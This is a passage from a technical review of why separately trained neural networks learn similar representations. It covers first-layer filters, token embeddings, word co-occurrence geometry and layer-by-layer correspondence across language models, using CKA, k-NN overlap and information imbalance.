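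Untrained first layers can be similar to one another despite the near-zero correlations with the starting weights. Random filters respond about equally to every component, so their profiles are almost flat, and the correlation between a flat line and anything else is mostly noise. This equal sensitivity also lets random filters pass on the structure of the image nearly unchanged. In the raw colour values, points ten pixels apart have a correlation above 0.5. Random filters leave this almost exactly as it was, while trained filters reduce it to about 0.2. Training therefore makes the first layer's output less like the raw pixels, and it changes different networks in much the same way.

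### Why gradient descent produces this profile

To explain the common direction, Chowers and Weiss analyse a much simpler network with one layer of filters and no non-linear steps. The output is the sum of the filters' responses, averaged over all positions in the image, and training reduces the squared difference between this output and a numerical label. Because the output depends only on the sum of the filters, every filter receives the same update at each step, so they only need to follow the average filter.

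Take one principal component with variance λ², and let a be the average filter's weight on it. Leaving out constants that are the same for every component, a step of gradient descent with step size η gives

new a = a + η(β − λ²a)

Here β is the average, over the training images, of the label multiplied by the amount of this component in the image. The weight stops changing when a = β/λ². Each step shrinks the remaining distance to that value by a factor of 1 − ηλ², so a weight that starts at zero reaches, after t steps,

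a = β(1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ²

The labels enter only through β. If they have no correlation with the component, β would be zero in an infinite dataset. A finite dataset always contains some accidental correlation, and its typical size is proportional to λ, because a component that varies more produces larger accidental products. Replacing β with a multiple of λ gives the profile:

e ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ

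True and random labels should lead to the same profile, because the labels have dropped out and only the variance of the patches, the step size and the number of steps remain. The random starting weights also hardly matter if they are small.

Two invented components, one with λ = 3 and the other with λ = 1, show how the profile changes during training with a step size of 0.01. The last two columns multiply each sensitivity by λ to give the component's contribution to the filter's output.

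| Steps | Sensitivity, λ = 3 | Sensitivity, λ = 1 | Output, λ = 3 | Output, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.204 | 0.096 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.326 | 0.331 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.333 | 0.993 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

After one step, the filter's sensitivities to the two components are in the ratio 3 to 1, the same as the components, so the filter exaggerates the difference between them. By step 40 it is about equally sensitive to both. By step 500 the ratio is nearly 1 to 3, so the two components contribute almost equally to the output. This equalising is called whitening, and it removes the correlations between neighbouring positions.

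Real training stops in between. By then the filters have whitened the components with large variance but have barely whitened those with the least, so they are most sensitive to intermediate frequencies. The formula also fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that alignment appears within the first epoch, since two networks trained for the same number of steps should have matching profiles from early in training.

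### From the linear model to real networks

The formula has a correlation of 0.90 with the profiles of ImageNet networks, 0.94 with VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with about 0.1 for random filters. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps that best fitted each network, so the formula predicts the family of shapes but not the exact curve.

They also tested the assumption that labels don't correlate with the components. In CIFAR-10 and a ten-class part of ImageNet, no category correlated noticeably with any component. They then broke the assumption by sorting the CIFAR-10 images by their energy in a single component and using ten equal groups as the new categories. The correlation between true-label and random-label profiles fell to around zero. When they instead amplified one component in every image, which changes the inputs but adds no information about the labels, the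 formula still matched. So a task can shape the first layer if its labels depend on small patterns of pixels, but the categories in ordinary photograph collections don't depend on them in this simple way.

The theory is weaker than the fit suggests, because the proof assumes that the size of β settles at its average once the dataset is large enough. But the spread of that size stays at about three quarters of the average however many images there are, since both shrink at the same rate. The formula therefore describes a typical profile, not that of any one network. Real classifiers have ten or more outputs, each with its own accidental correlations, and averaging over these may be why their profiles are so smooth.

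Matching profiles are also a looser kind of agreement than matching neurons. Suppose that patches have two components, and that one layer has the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) while another has two copies of (0.71, 0.71). Both layers have an energy of √0.5, or about 0.71, on each component, so their profiles are identical. But the second layer doesn't respond to a patch made of the first component minus the second. The profile also discards signs. Since the sign of β is a matter of chance, networks trained on true and random labels can share a profile while weighting many components in opposite directions. A correlation of 0.99 between profiles is therefore compatible with the AlexNet result that some first-layer neurons have no close match in another copy.

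The derivation also does not cover any layer after the first, so it can explain why a depth profile starts high but not how quickly it should fall.

### Tokens as inputs

A language model's tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, and the embedding layer replaces each token with a vector from a table. The model hasn't used any context yet, so every occurrence of a token gets the same vector. Some models, such as GPT-2, then add another vector for the token's position in the text.

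Models with random weights have similar embedding layers if they process the same texts with the same tokenizer. Random vectors in a wide layer are almost perpendicular, so when researchers average the token embeddings in each text, the dot product of two averages depends mostly on how many pairs of tokens match. For example, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the rug" each have six tokens if every word is one token. Of the 36 pairings between them, six match: four for "the", one for "sat" and one for "on". Neither sentence shares a token with "prices fell sharply in early trading". Any two models with this tokenizer will therefore represent the first two sentences similarly and the third differently from both, and their embedding layers will have a high CKA before training.

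When only the last token is kept, all texts that end in a full stop have identical representations at the embedding layer within each model, apart from any position vector. Texts of equal length also share the position vector if there is one. Most recent models supply position inside their attention layers instead, so it cannot affect the comparison until one layer later. It is unclear how much position adds to the measured similarity.

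Token counts can agree surprisingly well even with something that isn't a language model. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares language models that process descriptions of scenes with brain scans of people looking at the scenes. Plain counts of the tokens in each description matched the brain in much the same places as the models did. The token-count scores correlated at 0.68 with the best scores from any layer of the models.

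Many models also share much of their vocabulary. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) finds that the vocabularies of most tokenizer families overlap substantially, often by more than 60 per cent. Some developers reuse an existing tokenizer, as Meta did when it used GPT-2's for its OPT models. *TokSuite* (2025) provides 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, which could help isolate the effect of shared vocabulary. But these models also start from the same weights where possible, which may make them more alike than independent models.

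The influence of the tokenizer seems to fade with depth. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) measures how closely multilingual models align sentences across languages. Changing the tokenizer altered this alignment mainly in layers 0 to 8, while in layers 9 to 15 it was high with either tokenizer. The study compares languages within one model, so it bears only indirectly on similarity between models. If the pattern carries over, two models with the same tokenizer should be similar from the early layers, while two with different tokenizers should start out less similar and become more so towards the middle. This could explain some of the disagreement among published similarity profiles of language models.

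### Geometry from word statistics

Trained embeddings contain more than token identity. They place related words near one another, and for simple models there is now a proof that the text alone determines how. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied a close approximation of word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Let r be how often two words appear together, divided by how often they would do so by chance. In the basic version of the theory, training makes the dot product of their vectors approach

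M = 2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

which is 0 for words that meet at the chance rate, positive for words that meet more often and negative for words that meet less often. The vectors usually have too few dimensions to reproduce the whole table of M values. Training then keeps the table's largest eigenvectors, the patterns that account for most of it, and learns them roughly one at a time with the largest first.

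Suppose that the name of each season appears near itself three times as often as chance, near the adjacent seasons at exactly the chance rate, and near the opposite season a third as often. The values of M are then 1, 0 and −1. Two dimensions can reproduce them exactly:

| Season | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 |

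The seasons lie in order around a circle. A second network trained on the same text could have a rotated or reflected circle, but not a different arrangement of the seasons. CKA ignores rotations and reflections, so the two networks would score exactly 1.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extend this to real words. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, and they prove that this symmetry puts the months on a circle. The same symmetry puts historical years along a curved line. The predicted shapes closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

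They then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, and the circle remained. Words such as "ski" and "hurricane" are also seasonal, and how often they occur with each month is enough to recover the months' order. This matters when comparing models because two companies never train on exactly the same text. If thousands of words carry the same seasonal pattern, two different collections of web pages should produce nearly the same circle.

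Other papers have extended the theory. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the arrangement of words in a taxonomy, and *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) covers other kinds of symmetry. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes a similar argument for a simplified version of next-token prediction. All of these proofs concern models without context. In a real language model, "May" can be a month or a verb. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues show that when the prompt makes the meaning clear, the circle of months becomes rounder in later layers, so those layers evidently help shape this geometry.

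### Comparing embeddings between models

If word statistics determined the embeddings of large models as strongly as they determine word2vec's, models with the same tokenizer and similar training text should have matching embedding layers. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested this within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, they computed the similarity between every pair of tokens in a set of 20,000, then correlated these similarities between models of different sizes.

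Most correlations were high, but they were low among the Gemma 2 models and among the input embeddings of the larger Llama 3 models. The output embeddings of those Llama 3 models, which turn the final layer's activations into scores for each possible next token, correlated well.

The Llama result fits poorly with the view that shared inputs force the similarity. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama 3 models are "tied", meaning they use a single table for input and output embeddings. The larger Llama 3 models have separate tables, and their agreement is on the output side. The tied models' high scores may therefore come from the demands of prediction rather than from the input. Lee and colleagues leave the cause open. They also found that most tokens in all three families, including in the Llama 3 input embeddings, have similar relationships to their ten nearest neighbours in each model, so the models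 differ mainly in the wider arrangement of tokens.

None of this removes the similarity between models that comes from token identity. Two models can differ on whether "cat" is closer to "dog" or to "mat" and still both give similar representations to texts that share many words.

Input embeddings may differ between models partly because of word frequency. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, followed the embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B through training. They split the thousand most frequent words into groups of a hundred and compared each group's arrangement with its random starting arrangement. Only the hundred most frequent words kept no similarity to their starting arrangement. A model updates a token's input vector only when the token appears in the text, so it updates the vectors of rarer words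 less often. Part of their arrangement therefore still depends on the random seed, which another model wouldn't share.

Word frequency also gives models something in common. Papadimitriou and Prince found that words of similar frequency rank moved closer together throughout training, long after correlations with word meaning had levelled off. Since most large collections of English text rank common words in much the same order, separately trained models should all acquire this pattern.

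Models from different families agree, but only partly. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) compared the 100 nearest neighbours of about 45,000 tokens that three multilingual families share. Models in the XLM-R family had up to 60 neighbours in common. The smallest BLOOM model shared only 5 to 10 with other models, though chance would give about 0.2. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compared 7,460 first names that are single tokens in every model tested. The average CKA was 0.69 within families and 0.54 between them. Shared word statistics could explain the agreement between families. The higher similarity within families has many possible causes, because related models often also share training text, design and developer.

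### Varying the data and the task separately

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of shared data and shared tasks. In their data experiments, two models of the same design learned the same task from training sets that overlapped by 0 to 100 per cent. The models included ResNet18 classifiers, small language models and an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. With a few exceptions for the autoencoder, CKA rose steadily with the overlap.

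The task experiments used a set of images showing shapes and digits in various colours. Both networks received identical images, but the overlap between their labels varied. At the lowest overlap, one network predicted the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each predicted two attributes, with one in common. At the highest, both predicted all three. CKA again rose with overlap, even though the images never changed.

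To compare the two factors, they calculated the mutual information between the CKA score and the level of overlap, which was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for task and 0.747 when both varied together. Mutual information measures how predictable the relationship is, not how far CKA rises, and the task figure comes from one network design on one artificial dataset, so these figures don't show that tasks matter more than data. The number of categories also grew from 8 or 10 at the lowest overlap to 800 at the highest, so the networks had more to represent as well as more in common. When both factors varied together, CKA on familiar images fell as overlap increased for CIFAR-100 and for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

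Li, Vu and colleagues measured only the output of each network's main body, before the small final part that produces the answer. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Chowers and Weiss, whose random-label networks agreed in the first layer. If patch statistics alone shape that layer, neither kind of overlap should matter much there, because two separate samples of photographs have nearly the same statistics. Repeating the experiment at every layer would test this.

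Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, looked at how the quality and amount of data affect agreement. In their simplest case, a fixed linear rule plus random noise generates the answers, and two linear networks learn from separate samples. Let S be the strength of the rule relative to the noise, and α the number of training examples per input dimension. When α is greater than 1, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

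ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1))

With S = 5, this gives ρ = 0.91 at α = 3 but 0.33 at α = 1.1, and ρ falls to zero as α approaches 1. At α = 1, each network has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise, and the two samples have no noise in common. With fewer examples, a separate formula applies and some agreement returns, with ρ = 0.36 at α = 0.5. More noise lowers the agreement both above and below α = 1. At α = 3, for example, ρ drops from 0.91 to 0.67 when S falls from 5 to 1.

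Networks with ReLU followed the same pattern, except that their agreement never fell to zero. Convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10 also followed it. Umar and Laio replaced some of the labels with random ones, and the more they replaced, the less the networks agreed in the penultimate layer, even though each pair had started from the same weights. Random labels weaken agreement near the output but barely change the first-layer profile. The two studies use different measures, but one would expect this contrast if inputs shape the early layers and the task shapes the late ones.

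In language models, the effects of shared data extend to the output. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 models 250 factual prompts and converted the activations at several depths into lists of the 20 most likely next tokens. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either list. Near the final layer, Pythia models of different sizes trained on identical data scored 0.48, and models with no documented relationship scored 0.22. Some of this overlap comes from tokens that are common whatever the prompt. As a shuffled baseline, they paired lists from different prompts, which scored 0.089 for models with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for models with different ones. Subtracting each pair's own baseline left 0.35 for models trained on identical data and 0.17 for models with no documented relationship.

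The effect of shared training data did not depend on a shared design. At the output, RWKV, a recurrent network trained on the same collection of text as Pythia, matched the Pythia models as closely as they matched one another. The chance that a related pair of models outscored an unrelated pair also rose with depth, from 72 per cent a quarter of the way through the network to 90 per cent at the output. The early figure may be too low, because activations at that depth do not yet convert well into predicted tokens.

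An effect of the training data that grows stronger towards the output doesn't seem to be forced by the inputs. In language models, though, the effect of shared inputs is hard to separate from the effect of a shared task. The training text supplies both the inputs and the correct next tokens, so two models trained on the same corpus also share a task. Researchers can't relabel the text to separate the two, as they can with pictures of coloured digits.

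## The view that language models pass through the same stages

A language model must join tokens into words and work out how the words relate before it can predict the next token. Some of these steps depend on others, so separately trained models may carry them out in the same order even when they differ in size and design. If so, their layers should match best at corresponding depths. Wolfram and Schein found this pattern in every pair of models they compared. Researchers agree less about whether language models are most alike near the input, in the middle, or at no particular depth.

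### The diagonal across 24 models

Wolfram and Schein used 24 models whose weights are public, made by Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. The models range from about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Nearly all are transformers, but one, Falcon Mamba, is a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Each model processed the same 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news articles. The researchers recorded the last token's activations at the end of every layer, then computed mutual k-NN with k = 10 for every pair of layers in every pair of models. They measured how close two texts were by the angle between their activations.

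For one text, an introduction to a series on training for ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma shared 7 of the 10 nearest neighbours. These include a quiz about a baking programme and a report of charges filed in a Swedish court. The subjects are unrelated, but many of the neighbours end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, and both layers may be responding to that. The neighbours are different near the end of the two models. Layer 30 of Llama has none of the neighbours that layer 10 had, but it shares 6 out of 10 with layer 40 of Gemma. Wolfram and Schein found no surface feature that connects this second group of neighbours.

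Chance can't explain this much agreement. If each layer picked 10 neighbours at random from the other 2,047 texts, two layers would share about 0.5 per cent of their neighbours on average. Wolfram and Schein calculate that an average score of 0.4 over all the texts would then have a probability of about 10 to the power of −143,449.

In the layer-pair matrices, the high scores lie along a diagonal from the models' first layers to their last. The diagonal bends when one model has many more layers than the other, as with Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers). Their early layers correspond almost one to one, while many middle layers of Llama correspond to a few in Mistral. The late layers all resemble one another, which blurs the diagonal there. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs roughly the same 15 to 20 layers to parse text, whereas the more abstract work in the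 middle is optional and a small model can compress it.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with comparing layers at equal relative depth. If layer 15 of Mistral matches layer 15 of the larger Llama, their relative depths are 0.47 and 0.19. A comparison at equal relative depth would instead pair Mistral's layer 15 with Llama's layer 37 or 38. Wolfram and Schein also report that the best matches stay close to proportional positions, so the one-to-one correspondence can hold only loosely for models with very different numbers of layers.

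To see whether similarity changes with depth, they measured how similar each layer is to its best match in the other model. The profiles are roughly flat, with middle layers matching about as well as early and late ones. But a best-match profile can be flat even when the matching layers sit at different relative depths, as it was for the invented networks P and Q.

### Two tests of the diagonal

To test whether the diagonals could be accidental, Wolfram and Schein compared scores inside and outside their diagonal band. If the longer model has n layers and the shorter one has m, the band contains every pairing of layer i in the longer model with layer j in the shorter one for which

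j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

For Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), the band pairs each Llama layer with 11 Gemma layers and covers 26 per cent of the table. Every pair of models had a higher average inside the band.

A t-test gave p-values of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷, where the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no diagonal. However, a t-test treats the cells of the table as independent. Adjacent layers of a transformer have similar activations, because each layer adds its result to the activations it receives, so a single chance resemblance could raise the scores of many neighboring cells.

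Their second test, a block bootstrap, allows for such patches. It cuts the table into overlapping blocks of 5 by 5 cells, then assembles randomly drawn blocks into a new table of the same size. Cells within a block stay together, but the blocks land in random places, which destroys any large diagonal. For each pair of models, the researchers built 100,000 of these scrambled tables and counted how many had at least as large a difference between the band and the rest as the real table. For most pairs, none did. The highest p-value was 0.0048 with these blocks and 0.0154 with blocks of 10 by 10. Because every p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, they conclude that all the pairs have a diagonal.

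The test is easy to pass when two models have very different numbers of layers. For Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have 80 and 16 layers, the band covers 81 per cent of the table. Passing then shows only that the early layers of one model match the late layers of the other poorly. Several of the 24 models are also fine-tuned versions of others in the set, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

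### What a diagonal rules out

The table has a diagonal of high scores only if a text's neighbours change with depth inside each model, and change in much the same way in both models. If every layer of every model grouped texts by one obvious property, such as their last word, any two layers would agree and the whole table would have high scores. If the neighbours instead depended on each model's random starting weights, the whole table would have low scores.

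Wolfram and Schein produced something close to the first case by replacing the texts with 2,048 strings of 100 random letters, digits and punctuation marks. Early and late layers of different models were similar regardless of depth, because they grouped the strings by their last few characters. For example, the neighbours of a string ending in "Uc" also ended in "Uc". Middle layers were not similar between models, and there was no diagonal. The models, the measure and the token position were unchanged, so the diagonal must depend on some property of web text that random strings lack.

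Both distinct stages and gradual change would produce a diagonal. For example, each layer's representation might mix information about the current tokens with information about the likely next token, with the mix shifting steadily toward the next token in deeper layers. Two models that receive the same texts and have the same task would then match best at similar depths, even though neither has separate stages.

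Wolfram and Schein also did not compare untrained networks. They estimated chance agreement using randomly picked neighbours and scrambled tables, neither of which shows how much two networks would agree on these texts before training. The neighbours change between layer 10 and layer 30 of Llama, so the raw input alone probably does not determine them throughout a trained model. But this change does not show how much of the agreement at each depth depends on training.

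### Changing the language or the training

Wolfram and Schein gave English book passages to one model and their German translations to another. Translation removes most of the tokens that the two texts would otherwise share. Agreement fell, but a weak diagonal remained, and middle layers matched one another better than they matched early or late layers. Names and punctuation can survive translation and may explain some of this similarity, but the match between middle layers probably reflects the passages' meaning at least in part.

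Wolfram and Schein also compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow users' requests. On web text, the two models had a strong diagonal at every depth. On prompts that test how well a model follows instructions, their later layers were much less similar. The late drop in similarity therefore depends on the inputs as well as the models. Wolfram and Schein suggest that early layers parse text in ways that both versions need, while the tuning targets the work of late layers. They note that Google may also have designed the tuning to change only the later layers.

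Earlier studies found a similar effect with other kinds of fine-tuning. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on four language tasks and found that the top layers changed most. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) analysed copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some copies had learned to use grammar, and others relied on how many words the two sentences shared. CKA could distinguish the two groups in the later layers but not in the early ones. These copies started from the same trained model, so they show where fine-tuning makes models diverge, which may not be where separately trained models differ.

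### Studies in which early layers agree most

Wu and colleagues compared versions of ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet with 3 to 24 layers. Most of the ELMo models are recurrent networks, and all the other models are transformers. The GPT models are trained to predict the next word, BERT to fill in hidden words in a sentence, and XLNet to predict the words of a sentence in varying orders. The researchers ran all the models on sentences from the Penn Treebank, which linguists have annotated for grammar, and compared the activations for every word.

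Across different designs, lower layers were more similar than higher ones, most clearly with CKA. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lower layers being closest to the input, which is the same for every model. Comparing every word probably strengthens the effect, because repeated uses of a word still have nearly the same representation in each model's first layers. Wolfram and Schein use only one token from each text, perhaps often a full stop, so word identity is less able to raise the scores for early layers.

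Training tasks may explain much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Wolfram and Schein's models all learned to predict the next token, but Wu and colleagues' models were trained on different tasks, so their later layers were less likely to be similar. One ELMo variant replaced the recurrent network with a transformer but kept ELMo's training task. Outside the ELMo family, it was more similar to GPT than to BERT or XLNet, which suggests that the task matters.

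Wu and colleagues also saw a diagonal pattern when they compared BERT-base, which has 12 layers, with BERT-large, which has 24: layers matched best at the same relative depth. XLNet and BERT did not line up this way, because XLNet's lower layers were more similar to BERT's higher ones. In parallel work, the researchers found that BERT needed mostly its higher layers to do well on several language tasks, whereas XLNet's lower and middle layers were enough. The two models may therefore go through similar stages at different depths, in which case comparing them at the same relative depth would miss some of the similarity.

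Unlike Wolfram and Schein, Wu and colleagues included some untrained models. These mostly differed from the trained ones, but many of their layers resembled the trained models' bottom layers. One reason may be that an untrained network passes its input upwards without much meaningful processing. If so, part of the similarity in the lower layers doesn't require learning.

Brown and colleagues found that the first few layers were very similar across Pythia models of different sizes, which share a design, a tokenizer and training text. They used CKA to compare models with 1, 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each comparison used all 1,024 tokens of a passage, and they averaged the results over 1,000 passages. They think the similarity may arise because early layers in all the models combine tokens into more useful units, for example by responding strongly to "birthday party" as a phrase.

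The layers of the largest model also fell into three blocks: the first three layers, the last layer, and everything in between. Similarity was high within each block and low between blocks, and the same pattern appeared when layers were compared across models. Sharp boundaries fit distinct stages better than a steady shift from input to output. But CKA gives great weight to extreme inputs, like input D in the toy example, so a few tokens with unusually large activations could also produce blocks.

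The middle layers of the 1 and 1.4 billion parameter models were substantially similar to those of the largest one. But the 2.8 billion parameter model's middle layers had low similarity to those of all three others, and its first block had two layers instead of three. Brown and colleagues point out that its attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens, are unusually small. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) later excluded this model from their comparison in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* because its results were inconsistent with those of its neighbours in the family. They suspect a corrupted file or failed training. The low similarity may therefore be due to a fault in this model rather than a general effect of size.

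### A peak of intrinsic dimension

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that different models have similar representations during a phase that usually begins well before the middle layer. They identified this phase from the shape of each model's representations, without first comparing models.

A layer with 4,096 neurons represents each text as a point in 4,096-dimensional space, but the points usually lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe that surface locally. It can be estimated from how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If points are spread evenly along a line, finding twice as many neighbours requires going twice as far. On a flat sheet it requires going 1.41 times as far,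 and in ten dimensions only 1.07 times. In general, the ratio is 2^(1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues measured these ratios for each layer and found the value of d that best fit them.

The five models tested were OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The inputs were 20-token extracts from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and the researchers kept the last token's activations. Intrinsic dimension was in the tens in all the models. In four of them, a peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. OPT's peak came later, at layers 17 to 23. Most of the models had a smaller second peak near the end, though in OLMo it was as high as the first.

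To compare models, Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance. For each text, one finds its nearest neighbour in layer A, then looks up how close that neighbour is in layer B, where rank 1 is the closest. With N texts,

Δ(A→B) = 2 × (average rank in B) / N

The value is near 0 if A's nearest neighbours are also very close in B, and about 1 if A gives no information about B. The measure is asymmetric because A can predict B better than B predicts A.

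In every pair of models, the layers at one model's peak had low imbalance with the layers at the other's. This included pairs with OPT, whose peak barely overlaps in position with the others'. The models' representations are therefore similar when they reach a similar phase, even at different relative depths, which is good evidence for the stages view. The similarity is fairly loose, however, because Cheng and colleagues counted values up to 0.1 as low, which with 10,000 extracts means an average rank of up to 500. They also found low values outside the peaks, so being at a peak may be sufficient for two models to have similar representations but isn't necessary.

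CKA gave broadly similar results. RSA and a measure of neighbourhood overlap did not give interpretable patterns, although Wolfram and Schein found clear diagonals using a measure of neighbourhood overlap.

Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover properties of a sentence from each layer. The sentence's length and the words it contained became harder to recover as the peak began. Probes that detect swapped words, a nonsensical noun or verb, or clauses in the wrong order were at or near their best accuracy during the peak. In OPT, whose peak is late, these changes also came late. Some information about individual words returned towards the final layers, presumably because the model has to predict a specific next token.

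Models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and the model's prediction error was 0.65. This may be because analyzing the text earlier leaves more layers for refining the prediction, but with only five models, other differences between them could also explain the correlation.

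The peak depends on training and on meaningful text, since it is absent in untrained models and much lower when the tokens are in random order. These controls concern dimension, so they do not show whether untrained models would also resemble one another at the same depths.

### Different inputs with the same meaning

In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) used information imbalance to separate agreement about meaning from agreement about words. In their main experiment, they ran English sentences and their translations into six other languages through a single model, DeepSeek-V3. The sentences came from novels and were 40 to 80 tokens long. The researchers removed the last two tokens of each sentence because these were usually punctuation, which could make unrelated sentences look alike.

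In all six languages, the two versions predicted each other best in the central layers and worst at the input. Hungarian had the same curve as the others but weaker agreement. Shuffling the translations brought the imbalance close to 1 at every layer, so the peak depends on pairing sentences that mean the same thing.

A similar peak appears when two models process different languages. When Llama3-8B processed the English sentences and DeepSeek-V3 processed the Hungarian ones, the central layers again predicted the other model best, and comparisons with the first layers gave very poor results. This supports Wolfram and Schein's more limited English–German finding.

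When both models received the same English sentences, imbalance was very low in the first layers, rose briefly at a relative depth of about 0.1, then fell to its lowest level and stayed there until about halfway through. The early agreement is missing for translations, so it must come largely from the shared words. The agreement in the middle layers appears in both experiments and seems to come more from meaning.

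In the second half of the layers, DeepSeek-V3 predicted Llama's neighbours much better than Llama predicted DeepSeek-V3's. A symmetric measure such as CKA cannot detect this difference, so a drop in its score in the late layers could mean either that the models had learned unrelated things or that one had kept information the other lacked.

Measured similarity also depends on which tokens are used. Averaging over the last 20 tokens gave a much clearer peak in similarity in the middle layers than using the last token alone. On English and Italian sentences, the highest neighbourhood overlap was about 0.4 with averaging and 0.1 with the last token. Information about a sentence's meaning is apparently spread over many tokens, so studies that use only the last one may underestimate how similar models' middle layers are.

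Acevedo and colleagues did a comparable experiment with photographs. Instead of giving a network the same photograph twice, they compared its representations of two different photographs from the same category, such as two accordions. They tested two networks:

| Network | Training task | Lowest imbalance | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageGPT | predict the next pixel | about 0.65 | 42% of the way through |
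| DINOv2 | give matching outputs for altered versions of an image | about 0.35 | last layer |

ImageGPT's training and curve both resemble a language model's. Its imbalance rose again after the middle, to about 0.85 at the last layer. The same layers of these networks were also the most similar to DeepSeek-V3's representations of image captions. The central peak may therefore result from predicting the next item in a sequence, which requires a model to return from general meaning to specific detail. This is a suggestion more than a finding, because the comparison involves only two networks, which also differ in other ways.

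### What each layer organises text by

Two layers can occupy the same place in a sequence without representing the same things. Jalouzot and colleagues examined this in 43 models from 10 families, including transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models about 7,700 generated sentences containing relative clauses, such as "that the boy saw", and labelled each sentence with 12 features, including the type of clause and the frequency of certain words.

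For each layer, they fitted a formula that predicts the distances between sentences from differences in these features. They then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. If scrambling the clause type makes them much worse, for example, the layer places sentences with different types of clause far apart. The list of these increases in error, one for each feature, is the layer's linguistic signature. Unlike a probe, which shows only whether a layer contains certain information, a signature shows which information determines the distances that similarity measures compare.

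The formula's predictions correlated with the actual distances at only about 0.2 in early and late layers, but at 0.5 to 0.7 in middle layers. In many models, grammatical features mattered most in the middle layers. This fits the idea of a shared middle stage. The formula fit best at a similar position in models of the same family, but that position varied between families.

Models from the same family also had similar sequences of signatures. In many families, the sequence formed a loop, with the last layers returning close to the first. Two other results also suggest that late layers resemble early ones. Cheng and colleagues recovered information about individual words near the output, and Wolfram and Schein found that early and late layers were similar in their test with random strings.

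The sequences varied considerably between families. For example, at similar relative depths, clause type strongly organised layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B and layer 21 of Mamba-790M, a much smaller state-space model, but it had little importance in layer 16 of Qwen3-4B, which is closer to Pythia in size and design. Across all 43 models, release date and family predicted similarity best, and the broad type of design added little to the prediction. Language models may therefore share a general progression from words to grammar and meaning and back to words, but differ in which features dominate at each point. The evidence covers only one kind of sentence and 12 chosen features, so the models could agree more, or less, on other aspects of text.

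### Sparse features and single neurons

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate them by representing a layer's activations with a few active features out of thousands. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used these features to compare pairs of models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. It paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other that was active on the most similar set of tokens. Each feature also has a direction in its layer's activation space, and the paper used SVCCA and RSA to test whether the directions of the paired features were arranged similarly in both models. In middle layers, the arrangements were much more similar than with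 random pairings.

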